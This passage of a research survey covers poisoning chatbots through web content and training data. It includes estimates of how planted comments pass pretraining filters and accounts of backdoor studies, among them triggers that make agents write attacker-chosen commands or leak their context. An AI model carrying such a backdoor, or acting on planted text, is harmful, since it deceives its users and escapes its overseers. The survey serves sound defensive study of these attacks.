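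The data void explanation fits the citations well, but it conflicts less with deliberate manipulation than the paper's title suggests. It explains why a chatbot ends up with a bad source, but not who put the source there or why, which is the question about Russia. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the network copies pro-Kremlin stories wholesale, whether or not Western media cover them, rather than concentrating on neglected topics. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without targeting them.

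Their results are also weak evidence about training, because links come from search and don't show whether the model had already learned a claim. Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim used Pravda links as support. The other 17 could have come from sites that had copied the story, from the model's training, or from a tendency to go along with the question. Copying is plausible because DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found the network's sites cited on Wikipedia and in X's Community Notes, which are corrections that users attach to posts. A chatbot that picks up a claim from either place may never link to Pravda.

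The difference between 33% and 5% partly reflects what the two teams asked. Alyukov and colleagues included prompts about well-known falsehoods, which chatbots reject easily, and they ran the test a month after NewsGuard's report had attracted wide attention. Companies sometimes fix the particular answers auditors complain about, so a retest with some of the same prompts may produce better results than a test with new ones. Alyukov and colleagues call their study preliminary.

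NewsGuard's later figures cover more than the Pravda network. In August 2025, NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 35% of answers, nearly double the rate a year earlier, while the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* linked both changes to the spread of live web search. Chatbots that had once said they lacked recent information now searched for it, and sometimes found pages containing false claims.

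The newest audit is more encouraging. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the US broadcaster and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote a neutral question and a leading one about each story, and in July put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access. NPR's standard was strict. An answer had to challenge the claim at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion, and mixed answers counted as failures. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, compared with 48.2% in the Pravda audit. The two audits used different stories, chatbots and styles of question, so the difference doesn't show how much chatbots have improved, but they probably have.

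NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search, which the earlier audits had not done. Chatbots completely failed to challenge a story less often than a page of search results did, while the AI summaries above search results did so more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's failed on most. Chatbots and summaries cited state-linked media about as often as search engines did, so the difference lies largely in how the models used their sources. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" answers included useful context.

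Chatbots do worse than these averages on some topics. Chinese chatbots failed to debunk 53% of false claims about China in NewsGuard's *August AI Risk Briefing*. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. This supports the data void explanation, but somebody may still have planted the questionable sources.

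### Full Fact's tests

Fact-checkers see the same problem with everyday rumours. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online, before and after publishing its own checks. It counted 39 major errors in the first five months, including one about an image of a Ryanair cabin and others about wars and royal quarrels. Some errors were corrected within days, with the chatbots citing Full Fact's articles, but others persisted.

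The tests measure error and do not prove manipulation. A model can misjudge an AI-generated picture without having read anything false about it, and people spread most rumours without trying to influence chatbots. The 39 errors are also a count, not a rate. But the corrections suggest that a single reliable page can be enough to change an answer once it fills the gap. Full Fact had seen false posts have the opposite effect a year earlier. *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information* reported that Google's image search tool failed on at least ten misleading video clips, and in four cases its AI summary repeated the false claim from social media.

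### Retrieval or training?

When a chatbot gives a false answer, the simplest way to find out where it came from is to ask again with search turned off. Let F be the set of answers that repeat the false claim. The effect of the fetched material is then

p(F | S ⊕ U ⊕ C) − p(F | S ⊕ U)

Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong ferry time in 14 of 20 attempts with search on and in 1 of 20 with it off. The fetched pages then almost certainly caused most of the errors. If it is wrong 14 times either way, the cause is probably something else, perhaps its training.

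A single pair of answers is not enough, because a chatbot's answers to the same prompt vary. Alyukov and colleagues gave the same prompt to several copies of each of four chatbots. Gemini's answers differed on whether to support the false claim in 17% of comparisons, while the other three chatbots' answers differed in only 3% to 4%.

Even with many repeats, the test can miss errors or misidentify their cause. Without search, a chatbot may decline to answer, as many did in 2024, and a refusal can hide a false claim that the model has learned. An error that persists without search doesn't prove that anyone poisoned the training data, since the model may be guessing or accepting the premise of a leading question. Turning search off may also change the operator's instructions or the model that answers, so the retrieved pages are not always the only difference. Retrieval and training can also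 cause an error together, if training has made the model too ready to trust a certain kind of page.

Someone who controls the search software can run a better test by leaving search on and removing only the suspect page. If the false claim disappears, that page was responsible. Ordinary users can't do this, and they can't rely on the links either. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found, according to NPR, that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews.

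Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing their topics. Before publishing, they asked all ten assistants about each topic and used it only if none gave a substantive answer. When the markers later appeared in answers, they could only have come from the planted articles. An assistant that repeats an hour-old post has almost certainly found it by searching. The chatbots that corrected themselves within days of a Full Fact article probably also did so through retrieval, because developers seldom retrain a model that quickly.

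None of these tests can show who wrote a false page or whether the writer meant to deceive anyone. The Pravda audits also cannot separate what the chatbots found online from what they had already learned in training, because Alyukov and colleagues used the chatbots' ordinary web versions, and NPR and NewsGuard gave every chatbot internet access.

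## How public posts and comments get into training data

Turning off search stops an assistant from fetching posts, but it doesn't remove what the model learned from posts in training. A post enters the training data only if a developer collects it, from the open web or from the platform, and it survives several rounds of automatic cleaning. Most research on poisoning has skipped these steps and assumed that the attacker could change the training data.

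### From a web page to a training set

Suppose someone posts the false ferry time in a comment under a travel blog. Most developers don't disclose the details of how they clean their training data, but the makers of Dolma 3, a large open collection of training text, have released theirs. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) uses Dolma 3's filters to estimate how often a planted comment like this would reach training data.

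The first step is crawling, in which a program downloads and saves web pages. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97% of the documents available for the training dataset Dolma 3. Some sites keep crawlers out with technical blocks or legal terms, so comments there are not collected. Extraction software then converts each saved page into plain text, removing menus and other boilerplate but keeping most comments.

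Rule-based filters discard pages with blocklisted addresses, unsuitable lengths, too many symbols or heavy repetition. A language filter keeps a page only if a classifier gives it more than a 65% probability of being in English and it contains at least two very common English words. Another classifier scores the quality of the remaining pages. Developers typically train quality classifiers to favour text that resembles Wikipedia or has educational value. Dolma 3 uses a separate quality threshold for each topic. Deduplication removes repeated documents. Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text in more polished prose.

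These filters judge whole pages, so the false ferry time may survive because the travel blog around it is well written.

Commercial developers describe similar steps in less detail. Meta, for example, removes duplicates and low-quality content. The *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) from SpacexAI, formerly xAI, lists quality filtering, deduplication and safety filtering. The EU's AI Act requires the company to publish such a summary.

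### What the platforms do with users' posts

A large social platform can give posts directly to an AI developer because it already holds the text. SpacexAI confirms that it used X posts to pretrain Grok 4.5 and says it excludes users who opted out, consistent with X's *About Grok*. It collected the data up to June 2026 and continues to refine the model on newer material, so a newer post may be used in training before an entirely new model is built.

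X also controls which other companies can use its posts. Its terms of service let it share content with them, as recorded by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policies. *Twitter/X will now allow third parties to train AI models* (Morris, 2024) reported that outside "collaborators" could train on user data starting in November 2024. *X changes its terms to bar training of AI models* (Mehta, 2025) reported that in June 2025, X barred outside developers from using its content to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most assistants. The ban covers material from X itself, but crawlers can still find posts that people quote on other sites.

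Meta trains its AI models on public Facebook and Instagram posts and on licensed data. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) announced that this would extend to public posts and comments by adults in the EU, who can object through a form. Meta said it had trained its models this way in other regions from the start. It does not use private messages unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI. Meta's privacy policy now also covers AI development "for third parties", and ConductAtlas' *AI Training on Public Content* (2026) found no direct opt-out in the policy.

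On an earnings call quoted by the blogger Werdmuller, Mark Zuckerberg estimated that the public images and videos on Facebook and Instagram exceeded all of Common Crawl. He also mentioned large numbers of public text posts and comments, but gave no comparison for those.

LinkedIn announced in September 2025 that it would train AI on profiles and posts from the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the UK, Canada and Hong Kong, in addition to the US members' data it already used, according to Bloomberg Law's *LinkedIn Returns to Training AI Models on EU and UK Users’ Data* (2025). LinkedIn's help page, quoted in JD Supra's *LinkedIn’s New Generative-AI Policy*, describes the purpose as training "content-generating AI models". Members can opt out, PPC Land reported. Sifaoui, Naidu and Schneider (2025) pointed out in *LinkedIn shares data with Microsoft and its subsidiaries to train AI models*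 that the data may also reach Microsoft, LinkedIn's owner.

Reddit licenses its users' posts to companies such as OpenAI, so a comment there can help train a model even if the commenter has never dealt with its developer.

Opt-outs give users some control over whether their posts are used for training, but they don't prevent poisoning, because an attacker has no reason to opt out.

### Earlier work on tampering with datasets

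*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to show in detail how an outsider could get material into widely used datasets. It identified two weaknesses.

One poisoning attack affects image datasets published as lists of web addresses and captions. The compilers check the images once, but each developer downloads them again later. In between, a website's registration may lapse, and its new owner can put a different picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues examined ten of these datasets, three of faces and seven of captioned images. For $1,000, an attacker could have gained control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. For two of the largest, $60 would have been enough to control 0.01%, a share at which earlier poisoning experiments had succeeded. The attacker could not have changed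 the captions, because they were part of the published list.

The other weakness affects collections that copy a site at regular intervals, as several do with Wikipedia. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the copying follows a predictable schedule, so an attacker can make a false edit just before a page is copied. The edit then stays in the copy even if an editor soon removes it from the live page.

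Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six adopted checks that reveal whether a file has changed. The team also told Wikipedia about the problem with its copies. They knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size.

Their work covered image collections and Wikipedia, which are a small part of what language models are trained on. Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Their work also didn't follow the planted material through the cleaning steps that determine what ends up in the training data.

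### How often a planted comment would survive

Graf and colleagues tried to fill both gaps in July 2026. They wrote the chance that a comment reaches the training data as a product:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(extracted, if so) × P(passes the filters, if extracted)

The researchers first looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from a late-2025 edition of Common Crawl and found them on 3.4%. To avoid risking harm to live websites or their users, they simulated posting by replacing existing comments in the saved copies with test comments averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the altered pages through the extraction software and filters.

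| Step | Share that passes this step | Share of all sampled pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| English filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The last three steps together kept 5.5% of the pages that reached them. The estimate is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the difference is too small to affect the argument. Deduplication removed none of the planted comments, presumably because the rest of the text on each page still differed.

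The planted text accounted for little of the loss. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted text, a difference Graf and colleagues did not consider significant. The English filter removes pages in other languages, so a developer who trains on many languages would keep more pages. Without that filter, and with everything else unchanged, the estimate would rise to about 0.33%. SpacexAI describes Grok's training data as multilingual.

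Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. The comparison is easy to misread because 0.13% is the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page succeeds, while Wikipedia's 0.067% is text already in the collection. An attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to affect 0.13% of them.

The estimate also treats every page with comments as open to the attacker. In a separate count in the paper's appendix, only 84,429 of 372,883 such pages, or 23%, let people comment without an account. If the attacker could use only those, the estimate would fall to about 0.03%. An attacker could create accounts, but spam filters and moderators would stop some comments on any site. Graf and colleagues acknowledge they could not see these protections in saved pages and may have overestimated the number of usable pages.

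### Rewriting and advertisements

The team separately tested rewriting by a language model, which the 0.13% figure does not include. They planted four kinds of text in pages that had passed every filter, then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rephrase the pages in the style of Wikipedia.

Claims that one product or company was better than another survived in 65.3% of the pages. Text meant to make a model produce gibberish survived in 1.2%, and text meant to make it repeat its instructions survived in 1.0%. The fourth kind paired harmful answers with a trigger. The content of the answers survived in 70.0% of the pages, but the trigger in 6.7%.

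Rewriting therefore removes most text that looks artificial, including backdoor triggers, but it keeps ordinary claims because it is meant to preserve meaning. If a developer rewrote every page, the estimate for a biased product claim would fall only from 0.13% to about 0.09%. A false ferry time written in a normal sentence would probably survive about as well, though the team did not test such factual details.

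Ad networks can also place text on many websites without asking the owners to approve each ad, but Graf and colleagues found no text ads in more than a million ad slots on 330,567 pages saved by Common Crawl. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. An ad usually appears only when a visitor's browser runs a script on the page, and Common Crawl saves pages without running scripts.

Some other crawlers do run scripts, so the team revisited 10,000 pages with a crawler that does. Most ad slots filled, but 76% of them held a separate frame from another website, whose contents did not become part of the page's text. Another 5.6% contained text directly in the page, none of it from advertisers. About two-thirds of that text was Google's own suggested topics, and the rest was stray code. Ad networks isolate ads for other reasons, but doing so also keeps them out of training data.

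These results apply only to ads that networks place automatically. The team left out sponsored articles, which a site publishes as part of its own content. The results also don't apply to promoted posts on a social platform, like those in the Grok scam, because those are still posts.

### What the comments did to models

To find out whether such text affects models trained on it, Graf and colleagues trained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters (weights). For each of three pairs of rivals (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna), they wrote 60 short questions with answers favouring one company. They mixed 40 of these into the training text and kept 20 for testing. The planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens.

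The test measured how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's choice than to the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained on clean data did so 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added at the lowest and highest rates, before and after post-training on clean safety and chat examples.

| Parameters | Before, 0.001% | Before, 0.1% | After, 0.001% | After, 0.1% | Effect remaining at 0.1% |
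|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 | 14% |

Before post-training, the effect was clear at every model size. At the highest rate, it was about 19 or 20 points for every model. At the lowest rate, it grew with model size, from 3.0 to 11.2 points. One likely reason is that the amount of training text was proportional to model size, so the largest model received about 20 times as much planted text as the smallest.

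Post-training removed much of this bias. At the highest rate, about 40% of it remained in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. The improvement with size is less certain at the lowest rate, where about 21% remained in the largest model. After post-training, the 1.3-billion-parameter model had a bias of two or three points at all three rates, even though the highest rate was a hundred times the lowest. The 709-million-parameter model was less biased at the highest rate than at the lowest. Differences this small may be partly due to chance.

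The planted text in the table imitated a chat transcript, which a filter could easily catch. Text that looked more like an ordinary comment worked nearly as well before post-training, adding 17 to 20 points. But the most natural-looking version, which had no labels marking the question and answer, lost almost all of its effect after post-training in the two largest models.

The experiment does not show what would happen to a commercial assistant. The models were tiny by current standards and went through only one kind of post-training. The test also compared the probabilities of two prepared answers, so readers might never notice a shift of three points in what a model writes.

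The two halves of the study also use different units, pages for the survival estimate and tokens for the poison rates, and a short comment is a small part of a page. If 0.13% of the pages in a training set each contained one planted comment of 37.5 words, and the average page had 750 words, the planted text would make up roughly 0.0065% of the total, which lies between the two lower rates in the experiment. Reaching even that share would require one attacker to place the same message on all of those pages. Changing how a model generally portrays a brand therefore looks difficult, but a backdoor may need far less planted text, since Graf and colleagues cite a study in which 250 documents were enough.

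### Private filters and licensed posts

Graf and colleagues tested one open pipeline and used Common Crawl in place of the developers' own crawlers. Commercial developers may crawl different sites, return to them more or less often, and filter more strictly. Any of these differences could raise or lower the estimate. Most of the comment sections in the sample were on blogs and other websites, so the 0.13% is not an estimate for a post on X or Facebook.

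Open web pages are only one of several sources of training data. According to Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, Meta, OpenAI and xAI each report six kinds: public datasets, licensed data, private data from third parties, pages from their own crawlers, user data and synthetic data. The survival estimate covers the kind of pages found in public datasets and the companies' own crawls.

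When a platform supplies posts directly, the first two steps in the estimate no longer apply, because a post doesn't need to be on a page that a crawler visits and can't be lost during extraction. This should make planted posts more likely to get through. But the platform also has information that a web page doesn't show, such as the account's age, its other activity and whether moderators have penalised it. A developer with this information could remove posts from fake accounts more effectively than Dolma 3's filters can. Neither SpacexAI nor Meta mentions such a check when describing its training data.

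Outsiders can't easily find out more. OpenAI says it obtained private datasets from third parties for GPT-6 Astra but does not name them. The EU form asks for the main websites crawled, but Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) refers readers to a page about its crawlers instead. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* reports that many such summaries are vague or incomplete and that none could be found for 46 models.

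xAI has gone to court to keep such information private. In December 2025 it sued to block a California law on the disclosure of training data, arguing that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint). The case was before an appeals court in July 2026, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. Secrecy has some security value, because an attacker who knows the filters can write text to pass them, and Graf and colleagues note that developers of open models are more exposed for this reason. They also expect models for less widely used languages to be more vulnerable, since the same number of planted comments makes up a larger share of the available text.

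## Backdoors planted through pretraining data

In Graf and colleagues' experiment, planted comments about Boeing or Pfizer had to compete with all the other training data about those companies. A backdoor avoids most of this competition because its trigger can be something that hardly ever appears in ordinary text. The planted documents may then be the only training examples of what comes after the trigger, and in some experiments a few hundred of them have been enough to create a backdoor.

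### How a model learns a rare association

Each adjustment to the weights in pretraining makes the correct next token more likely. If x is the text so far and y is the token that follows, the push on y's score is proportional to

1 − p(y | x)

When a model trains on a token it gave 90% probability, the gradient on that token's logit has a magnitude of 0.1, compared with nearly 1 for a token it gave almost no probability. A strange continuation after a trigger therefore has far more effect per token than a familiar sentence.

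Training on clean text does little to remove a backdoor, because the text doesn't contain the trigger, so the model never learns a different continuation for it. Clean text also preserves the model's ordinary behaviour. If the model started to write gibberish without the trigger, training on more clean documents would correct it.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean text can even strengthen a backdoor during fine-tuning. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on 600 examples that combined a cue with bird names no longer in use. Such names can lead a model to write like someone from the 19th century. After training on these examples alone, the model wrote this way in 8.1% of its answers to prompts with the cue. Adding 20,000 examples with current bird names and no cue raised that rate to 71.9%, while the rate for prompts without the cue stayed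 low.

This is probably because all 600 poisoned examples contained both the cue and a question about birds, so they didn't show which of the two led to the old-fashioned answer. The clean examples showed that the question alone did not. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones. Most pretraining text wouldn't resemble them that closely, so the effect may be weaker in pretraining.

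Standard capability tests miss backdoors because a backdoor can lower the score by at most the share of test questions that contain its trigger, and for a rare trigger that share is almost certainly zero. Poisoning also does little damage to performance on inputs without the trigger. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyzes a very simple classifier and finds that when a small share π of one class of training examples is poisoned, accuracy on clean inputs changes only in proportion to π². If π is 1%, the change is on the order of one part in ten thousand.

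### The 250-document study

Earlier experiments had usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested that assumption. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text. Half of the models received about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The rest, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, received either 10 or 40.

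The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. The documents trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger and to write normally otherwise. To test this, the researchers gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output, which is higher when the tokens are less predictable. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably worse.

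The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at all four model sizes. With 250, the trigger was raising perplexity by more than 200 at the end of training. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them.

The timing of the change also suggests that the number of poisoned documents is what matters. In Anthropic's charts, models with 500 poisoned documents began to produce gibberish about a quarter of the way through training, while those with 250 began around the halfway point or later. Both groups had been trained on roughly 100 to 200 poisoned documents by then, which would also explain why 100 in total were too few.

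If N poisoned documents average ℓ tokens each and the training set has T tokens, the poisoned share is

ε = N × ℓ / T

If an attacker needs to poison a constant share of the training data, the number of poisoned documents (N) must grow in proportion to the size of the dataset (T), but if the attacker needs only a constant number, the share shrinks as T grows. The poisoned documents in the study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000. The table shows how much the two assumptions differ.

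| Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a constant 0.0035% | Documents needed for a constant 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion (600M model) | 0.0035% | 250 | 7,100 |
| 40 billion (2B model) | 0.001% | 830 | 24,000 |
| 140 billion (7B model) | 0.0003% | 2,900 | 83,000 |
| 260 billion (13B model) | 0.00016% | 5,400 | 155,000 |
| 10 trillion (hypothetical) | 0.000004% | 208,000 | 6 million |

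One person could write 250 documents, but placing 6 million would take a large operation that somebody would probably notice. However, the last row is an extrapolation, and nobody has shown that 250 documents are enough for a training set of that size.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments. They resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

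However, the figure of 250 is best understood as the result for one simple behaviour, and a more complicated one may need many more examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs meant to give a small model a backdoor in its tool calls. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and it became common from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data, though the amount of clean data varied only fourfold.

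The study has other limits. A backdoor that produces gibberish is a nuisance, but it can't move money or leak a message. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

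The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* concludes that planting backdoors through pretraining data could be more feasible than people had believed. Anthropic agrees, but thinks publishing the result helps defenders more than attackers. It argues that attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their text into a training set, and that knowing how many documents they need doesn't solve this problem.

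### When the number matters and when the share does

A simple calculation suggests why a backdoor might need only a constant number of documents. Suppose m poisoned documents contain a certain phrase, and so does a share r of the N clean documents. Of all the documents with the phrase, the poisoned ones make up

m / (m + r × N)

If a trigger phrase never occurs in clean text, every document that contains it is poisoned, so adding clean data can't dilute the poison. A planted claim about a well-known company would be diluted, because clean documents also mention the company. If one clean document in 100,000 mentions it, 250 poisoned documents make up 71% of the documents that mention it in a collection of 10 million, but only 2.4% in a collection of a billion.

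*A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) treats a related problem more rigorously, using a model in which a learner estimates P separate quantities from D examples and each example bears on only one quantity. If a share ε of the examples is poisoned, each quantity has on average (1 − ε) × D/P clean examples and ε × D/P poisoned ones.

When D/P is small, each quantity has only a few clean examples, so a single poisoned one can push the estimate far off. The poisoned share then determines how many quantities are affected, but not how large each error is. When D/P is very large, every quantity has many clean and poisoned examples, and the poison shifts each estimate only slightly, in proportion to the poisoned share.

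The damage therefore grows with the poisoned share of the training data, ε, at a rate that depends on whether data are scarce or ample. The exact rates also depend on how common extreme examples are, and they assume that the learner limits the influence of those examples in the best way. At one intermediate frequency of extreme examples, the damage is proportional to √ε when data are scarce and to ε when they are ample. Cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth of its original size then cuts the damage to a tenth with scarce data and to a hundredth with ample data.

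Halder and colleagues measured how far poisoned data lowers a model's general quality on clean text. They did not measure whether backdoors work, so applying their result to backdoors is an inference, though a reasonable one. A rare trigger has few or no clean examples, so the number of poisoned documents should determine what the model learns about it, whereas a common subject has many clean examples, so the proportion of documents that are poisoned should matter more.

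Seddik and Seddik studied how strong a backdoor trigger must be when the poisoned share of the training data, π, is small. The required strength is proportional to π^(−1/2) if a classifier can only reweight features it already has, and to π^(−1/4) if it can learn new features and so build a detector for the trigger. If the poisoned share falls by a factor of 100, the first classifier needs a trigger 10 times as strong, and the second needs one about 3.2 times as strong.

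Tests on small image datasets confirmed these rates. In one test with handwritten digits and 1% poison, the attack success rate was 97% for the classifier that learned features and 15% for the other. Modern language models also learn their features, so the theory helps explain why a tiny share of poisoned data can be enough. But it doesn't prove that a constant number of poisoned examples is enough, because even when a model learns features, the trigger has to become stronger as the poisoned share falls.

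### What survives post-training

An attacker who poisons pretraining data usually cannot control post-training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether post-training on clean data removes what the model learned from the poison. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. They post-trained the models to be helpful and safe, first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers.

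Researchers tried to plant four behaviours in separate models, and three survived. Models poisoned to produce gibberish did so for up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger, and their output was as normal as that of clean models without it. Among models poisoned to repeat the contents of their context, those with more than 1 billion parameters leaked more of it than a handwritten attack extracted from clean models. The third surviving behaviour, favouring a certain product or false fact, needed no trigger and could affect anyone who asked about the subject.

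The fourth backdoor was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. By the team's measure, safety training removed it, but the trigger still changed the output, often making it incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn a more complex response, so a more capable model might give a different result. They also note that backdoors survived safety training in earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues, but those researchers had added them by fine-tuning after pretraining.

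The planted preferences may be less lasting than this experiment suggests. Graf and colleagues later found that, in their larger models, post-training removed most of a similar bias towards brands. The two teams used different models and post-training data, either of which might explain why their results differ.

The gibberish backdoor was much more durable, surviving post-training even when only 0.001% of the tokens, or about a million, were poisoned. This is a little over twice the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, so it is plausible that their gibberish backdoor would also survive. But the experiment can't show whether the number of poisoned tokens or their share of the training data matters, because every model was trained on the same amount of text.

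### From gibberish to actions

A backdoor is more dangerous in an agent because the planted behaviour can be a tool call. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make an agent issue a harmful command chosen by the attacker. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned at most 0.1% of the tokens.

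They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. During this post-training, the model learned first from example answers, then from preferences between answers, and finally by attempting tasks that software could check. The team compared two triggers and two ways of writing the poison, and repeated the main experiments with three random seeds.

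The researchers ran each of about 1,000 test prompts 32 times. They reported Pass@32, the share of prompts for which the agent wrote the harmful command at least once, and Pass@1, the share of all individual attempts in which it did. The table gives both for the more effective way of writing the poison, at a rate of 0.1% and after all three stages.

| Parameters | Stronger trigger, Pass@32 | Stronger trigger, Pass@1 | Weaker trigger, Pass@32 | Weaker trigger, Pass@1 |
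|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The trigger worked in about half of the attempts. The headline figure of 92.7% is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 32 attempts succeeded.

The earlier formula for independent attempts gives a Pass@32 of 44% for the 1.8% rate in the bottom row, but the actual figure was 10.5%. The successes were evidently concentrated in certain prompts and trained models, so retrying the same prompt helped less than it would have if the attempts were independent.

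Hu and colleagues justify Pass@32 by arguing that a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, while the attacker needs only one success. This makes sense for an agent that many people use, but Pass@1 better predicts what happens when one user's agent encounters the trigger once.

The controls make it very likely that the poison caused the behaviour. Models trained without poison never produced the command, with or without the trigger. After post-training, the poisoned models never produced it on a separate set of ordinary command-line tasks, and produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts on the test tasks with the trigger removed.

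Capability tests did not reveal the backdoor either. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After post-training, the poisoned models got the first part of a command right 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model.

Post-training made the backdoor more visible. With the stronger trigger, average Pass@32 for the largest models rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after the first stage of post-training, probably because the pretrained models had learned the association but not yet how to respond as agents. The next two stages hardly changed the rate.

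The rate rose with model size for both triggers. The poison and the total amount of text were the same at every size, so larger training sets don't explain the increase. But results varied widely between runs, with Pass@32 for the 1.7-billion-parameter models ranging from 24.4% to 83.5% under the stronger trigger. Three sizes, all small by current standards, are also too few to predict what would happen in a leading commercial model.

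The experiment measured what the agents wrote, without running the commands. A separate language model judged that more than nine in ten of the commands it checked would have worked.

### Hundreds of documents or hundreds of thousands?

A poisoning rate of 0.1% corresponds to roughly 500,000 documents in this study. Hu and colleagues also tested much smaller numbers of poisoned documents, with one run per setting. In five runs with 250 poisoned documents, covering all three model sizes, the agents never wrote the command after post-training.

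With 2,500 documents and the weaker trigger, Pass@32 for the largest model was 1.4%, and 0.07% of individual attempts succeeded. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the total in the 250 longer documents that had reliably made models produce gibberish in the earlier study. A specific command that has to survive post-training thus seems much harder to plant than gibberish.

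The three runs with 50,000 documents fit neither a constant number nor a constant share. All of them used the weaker trigger, and the table shows the results after post-training.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

If only the number of poisoned documents mattered, the three results should be similar, apart from any effect of model size. But if only their share of the training data mattered, the smallest model should have the highest rate. Each result comes from one run and the main experiments varied widely, so chance may explain much of the pattern. For now, the evidence that a near-constant number is enough is good for simple behaviours before post-training but weak for agents' actions after it.

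### What an attack on a platform assistant would need

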